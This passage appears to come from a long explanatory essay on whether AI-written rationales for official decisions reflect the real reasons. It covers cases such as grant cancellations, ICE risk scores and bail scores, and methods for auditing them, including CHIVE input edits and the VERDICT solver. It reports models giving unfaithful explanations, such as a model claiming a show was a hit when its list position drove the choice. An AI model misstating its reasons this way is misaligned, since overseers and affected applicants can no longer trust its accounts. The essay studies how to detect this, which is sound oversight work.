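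Even if Cushman is right, the benefit of rationalization comes from what people learn for later decisions. He calls it a "useful fiction" because it attributes reasons to processes that did not involve any. The office could adopt the officer's rule and publish it for future applicants, but it should not tell the café owner that the rule led to her refusal. A language model doesn't normally learn from a rationale after the conversation ends, so nobody benefits this way unless staff study the text or developers train a model on it.

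### Whether "humans do it too" excuses machines

An office that publishes a machine's rationale could argue that its officers' explanations were no more reliable. That may be true, but the experiments on people and on language models used different tasks, so they don't show which gives more accurate reasons. Either way, the argument supports checking both more carefully, and three differences make a machine's unreliable rationales harder to excuse.

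One is scale. Suppose that 50 officers each have a different bias, such as a dislike of certain surnames or accents. An applicant who appeals will often get an officer with a different bias. If the officers instead all rely on one model that is biased against certain surnames, an applicant with one of those surnames faces the same bias every time, including on appeal if the reviewer also uses the model.

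An officer who has to write a page for each refusal also has some reason to avoid refusing on weak grounds, because weak grounds take longer to defend. A model can defend a weak refusal as quickly as a strong one, so an office that uses a model can refuse far more applications without noticing that its reasons are getting weaker.

The third difference is cross-examination. In the census case, questioning officials under oath helped to show that the stated reason came after the decision, though a sincere official may still be wrong about her own motives. Questioning a model cannot show this, because the model has no separate memory of having decided.

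Models are also easier to test than people. The office can rerun the model without the inspector's note to see what it would decide, but nobody can make an officer decide again as if she had never read the note. Because this check is easy, an office has less excuse for publishing a machine's untested reasons than for trusting an officer's honest but mistaken account. The café owner would learn nothing from the rerun about the decision made on Monday, however, and would still need to question the head of the office about it.

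## How the cases compare, and how to test a new one

Rerunning a model can show what influenced its answer, but only records or testimony can show when an official made up her mind. The table lists the kind of evidence that exposed the problem in each main case.

| Case | Who was shown the deliberation | Link in doubt | Could the outcome have differed? | How anyone found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
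| ChatGPT and the humanities grants | DOGE staff and NEH's acting chairman, but not grant holders | Second | Perhaps for some grants; DOGE cancelled others despite the rationale | Court-ordered documents and testimony |
| ICE's risk score | Officers and supervisors | First | The tool could not recommend release, and New York officers rarely chose it | Press reports and a lawsuit for data |
| Cigna's PxDx | Patients, who were told of a doctor's review | The doctor's review, not the software | Yes if the software had not flagged the claim; probably not through the review | Journalists with internal records |
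| COMPAS and Eric Loomis | The judge and Loomis | Second | Not without the scores, by the judge's account; unknown with low scores | The judge's statement at a later hearing |
| ChatGPT in Cartagena | Readers of the ruling | Second | Probably not | The judge's disclosure and testimony |
| Chatbots in *Deleon* | Readers of the concurrence | Second | No, because precedent settled it | The judge's own account |
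| CK's credit score in Vienna | CK | First | Unknown, because the explanation did not fit the result | A court compared the two |
| Models given hints | Researchers | First | Yes, and the hint often changed it | Asking with and without the hint |
| Small models on easy questions | Researchers | First | Rarely through the model's own reasoning | Probes and removal of the reasoning |
| Panels of AI agents | Researchers | First | Sometimes, but usually with little gain in accuracy | Comparing votes before and after discussion |

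Nobody could have settled any of these cases by reading the machine's output alone. Researchers could rerun their models whenever they liked, but the grant holders and the detainees had to sue for records.

### Rigged tools, late tools and incomplete accounts

If a tool is rigged to exclude an answer, changing the facts can't produce that answer. ICE's risk score, for example, could not recommend release for anyone, however low the ratings. An outsider can detect this without seeing the program, because a long list of recommendations will contain no releases. The officials who removed the option are at fault, and they could restore it.

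An AI tool may work well even if an official consults it too late to affect the decision. ChatGPT could have given the Cartagena judge a different answer, but the Corte Constitucional found that he had already decided. A list of the tool's answers would not reveal this problem, because it would include some for each side. The useful evidence is a dated draft, an email or testimony that shows when the official decided.

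A model can pass both of those checks even when its own account is incomplete. It answers before the officer decides and gives different answers to different files, even if it never mentions the inspector's note. This can happen without any official doing anything wrong, and perhaps without anyone in the office knowing. Someone has to change the file and run the model again to find out.

An office can have more than one of these problems. With the humanities grants, ChatGPT gave its explanations after its answers, and DOGE then cancelled some grants despite those explanations.

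### Four steps for an overseer

An ombudsman or outside auditor could test a new case in four steps:

1. Record when the machine produced its rationale and when the official decided.
2. Have officials write down a provisional decision before they see the machine's answer.
3. Count how often they overrule the machine when it disagrees with that provisional decision.
4. Vary the rationale at random on test files and compare the decisions.

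For the first step, the software should save the file, the prompt, the model's version and every answer, including any that the office discarded. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping rationales even when a model may have written them after the fact, because they still show what the model treats as a good justification. Timestamps can prove that a rationale came after the decision, but they can't prove that it came before, because the head of the licensing office may have decided on Monday without writing anything down.

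The second step deals with part of that problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists known ways to keep human oversight real, including having officials make an independent judgment before they see the recommendation. It also recommends that officials give reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing with the machine, and that someone check a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

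Without a provisional decision, the count in the third step is easy to misread. Suppose an officer and a machine independently reach the same view on 900 of 1,000 files. They disagree on the other 100, and she keeps her own view on 90 of those. Her final decisions match the machine's answers 91 percent of the time, which looks like deference, but she changed her view to match the machine's on only ten files.

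*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that overseers should look at how long officials spend on each review and read some of the cases, because a high correction rate alone does not show good oversight. An official who overruled the machine at random would also have a high rate.

For the fourth step, the auditor should use closed or invented files, so that no real applicant gets a decision based on a made-up rationale. Officers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones.

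### Measuring influence

The result of the fourth step can be expressed as one number:

influence = refusal rate when the rationale says "refuse" − refusal rate when it says "approve"

Suppose an auditor runs the test at two offices. At each office, 100 randomly chosen files include a rationale for refusal and another 100 include a rationale for approval. The results are invented.

| Office | Refused when told "refuse" | Refused when told "approve" | Influence | Standard error | 95% range |
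|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 6.9 points | −12 to 16 |
| B | 80% | 35% | 45 points | 6.2 points | 33 to 57 |

The standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance if the auditor repeated the test with new files. For office A it is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.069

The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side of the result. At office B, the rationale clearly matters. At office A, the data are consistent with no influence, but also with an influence of 15 points, which would change about one decision in seven, so the auditor can't report that the rationale made no difference. To narrow the range to 3 points either side, she would need about 2,000 files in each group. If a few officers decide all the files, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because each officer's habits affect many decisions.

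The number combines the effect of the machine's answer with the effect of its reasons. To separate them, the auditor could give other officers only the word "refuse" or "approve". If that word alone had an influence of 43 points at office B, the paragraphs would have added only about 2. The office would be following the machine, but the published reasons would have had almost no effect on its decisions.

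### A bail score shown to some judges and not others

Researchers have already run part of this audit on real cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that rates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to require a cash deposit or to release the person on a signature. A computer calculated the score for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset.

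Their counts show how often the judge required cash:

| | Score recommended cash | Score recommended signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 14.9% (89 of 599) | about 28 points |
| Score shown | 51.6% (173 of 335) | 11.4% (70 of 613) | about 40 points |

Showing the judge the score added about 12 points to the gap, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 20. The gap was already 28 points when the judge had not seen the score, presumably because the judge's decisions and the score depended on some of the same facts, such as a long criminal record. An auditor who had only the bottom row might attribute the full 40 points to the score. Ordinary records can therefore greatly overstate a machine's influence, which is why the auditor has to assign the rationales at random.

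Agreement rates have the same weakness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges shown the PSA followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases even when the score was hidden. Showing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

The experiment tested what happens when a judge has no score, so it can't show what a judge would do with the opposite recommendation on the same file.

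### Testing an explanation by changing the input

An auditor also has to check the first link. Removing or substituting the reasoning tests whether it affected the machine's answer, but not whether the reasons given are the ones that matter. To test that, the auditor has to change the file, as in the invented reruns of the café owner's application.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automated version of this test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out surprising behaviour, proposes causes, and edits the prompt to test each one.

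In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The code named two values "max" and "min", though they were not a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one response.

The same method can expose a false reason in a model's trace. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An auditor at the licensing office could likewise move the inspector's note to the back of the file, or shuffle all the documents, without changing any facts.

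Karvonen and colleagues then used these results to test interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. In some runs it saw only the conversation, and in others it could also use one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
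- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features

None of the tools helped. For Gemma, Opus 4.8 scored an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools' output often described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

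This null result is good evidence against relying on these tools to certify a published rationale, but it does not rule out better tools. The two main models studied were fairly small, and the tools were allowed only to read activations, not alter them. Similar tools have helped in experiments where researchers had trained a model to hide an unusual behaviour, perhaps because a planted behaviour stands out more.

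The models' own explanations, requested afterwards, did not help predict the effects of edits either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that self-explanations improved predictions for every model it tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. The earlier research used decisions about structured data, such as a table of heart disease risk factors, while theirs used unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. If they are right, a model's explanation may be more reliable for a licence form with twenty fixed fields than for a folder of letters and emails.

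An office with access to its model can make an edit and count the resulting answers instead of having to predict the edit's effect. A full CHIVE investigation cost about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model. At that price, an office could test every refusal that someone appeals.

### VERDICT, a system that decides by explicit rules

Another approach is to build the system so that the stated reasons produce the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) describes VERDICT, which decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formal conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision. It also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse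 the decision. Finally, a language model puts the result into plain words but cannot alter the decision.

Suppose the licensing rules required an exit at least 90 centimetres wide and no more than one noise complaint in the past year. The language model would enter 80 centimetres and two complaints. The solver would return "refuse" and report that both had to change, so the café owner would know that widening the exit was not enough.

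VERDICT was more accurate than the systems that left the decision to the language model. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, it gave the reference answer 90.2 percent of the time with GPT-4.1, compared with 87.9 percent for the best of those systems. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 76.6 and 69.9 percent. A panel of GPT-5 judges wrote most of those reference answers, but VERDICT also had the best scores on 363 pairs with official human judgments. It disagreed with 59 of those judgments when using GPT-5-mini. In 31 of these cases, the patient's record lacked some information and VERDICT had filled the gap differently from the human judges.

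The researchers also tested whether the systems' stated reasons mattered to their decisions. They took patients whom a system had rejected, edited the records to remove the reasons it had given, and ran it again. The systems based on language models changed their decision in only 26.6 to 65.0 percent of cases. In some of the other cases, the system may have left out a reason. If a patient had two problems that were each enough for rejection and the system named only one, it would still reject the patient after that one was removed. But asking one system to list everything that would have to change raised the share of decisions that changed only from 48.9 to 57.7 percent.

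VERDICT's rate is 100 percent by construction when the edit applies to the formal conditions. When the researchers instead edited the written record and had the language model translate it again, the rate was 84.3 percent. That figure is uncertain because a clinician who reviewed 15 of the edited records used to test VERDICT considered only seven valid. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated a rate of 80.9 percent, with a range of 56 to 95 percent, which overlaps with the range for the best rival system.

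An unmentioned influence could still enter through the translation. The inspector's note might lead the language model to record a noisy evening as a formal complaint. Someone could find this error by comparing the entry with the file, whereas an influence on a free-form argument might leave no trace. VERDICT's design also suits rules better than discretion. It can apply a minimum width, but it can't decide whether a street has enough late cafés until someone turns that judgment into a rule.

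### Limits of the audit

High influence does not show that the reasons are good. In the fourth step, the auditor assigns rationales at random, so many of them argue for the wrong result. Office B's 45 points may mean that its officers believe whatever they read. The auditor should therefore include files with a known correct answer and check whether officers follow sound rationales more often than unsound ones. In Dane County, showing the score changed some decisions but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

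Overriding an algorithm can improve or worsen a decision, depending on which facts the person relies on. *Man and machine* describes research on 62 judges, some of whom did better than an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it lacked. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

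If the machine's text has little influence on an office's decisions, that is harmless as long as the office doesn't claim it has any. But if office A presents the text as its reasons, it should change either how it presents the text or how it decides.

Test files may also miss a decision made higher up. Officers could respond to every rationale in the test and still refuse the café owner because the head of the office had closed her street to late licences. The auditor should include test files from that street and compare the results with the office's real decisions there.

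Institutions may also adapt to the audit by changing the machine to match what officials already do, which lowers the override rate. ICE officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the risk tool's decisions in its first year, but only 7.6 percent after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, according to the technology site Motherboard, as quoted by Boing Boing (2018). *The Human Factor*, which draws on 1.4 million of the tool's assessments, describes how policy preferences shaped the tool as violations were added, removed and reweighted. An ACLU complaint alleges that after the 2017 change, New York officers treated a recommendation to detain as effectively binding. A count of overrides would have made the tool look steadily more influential, even though officials had been fitting it to their own policy.

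Officers can adapt too, by looking at the machine's answer before they write their provisional view, or by taking more care with files that look like tests. An outside auditor can make this harder by keeping the logs, hiding the machine's answer until the officer has saved her view, and reviewing every change to the software. The auditor also needs to repeat the audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually moved back towards their old habits, so an audit in the tool's first months could have found an influence that later faded.
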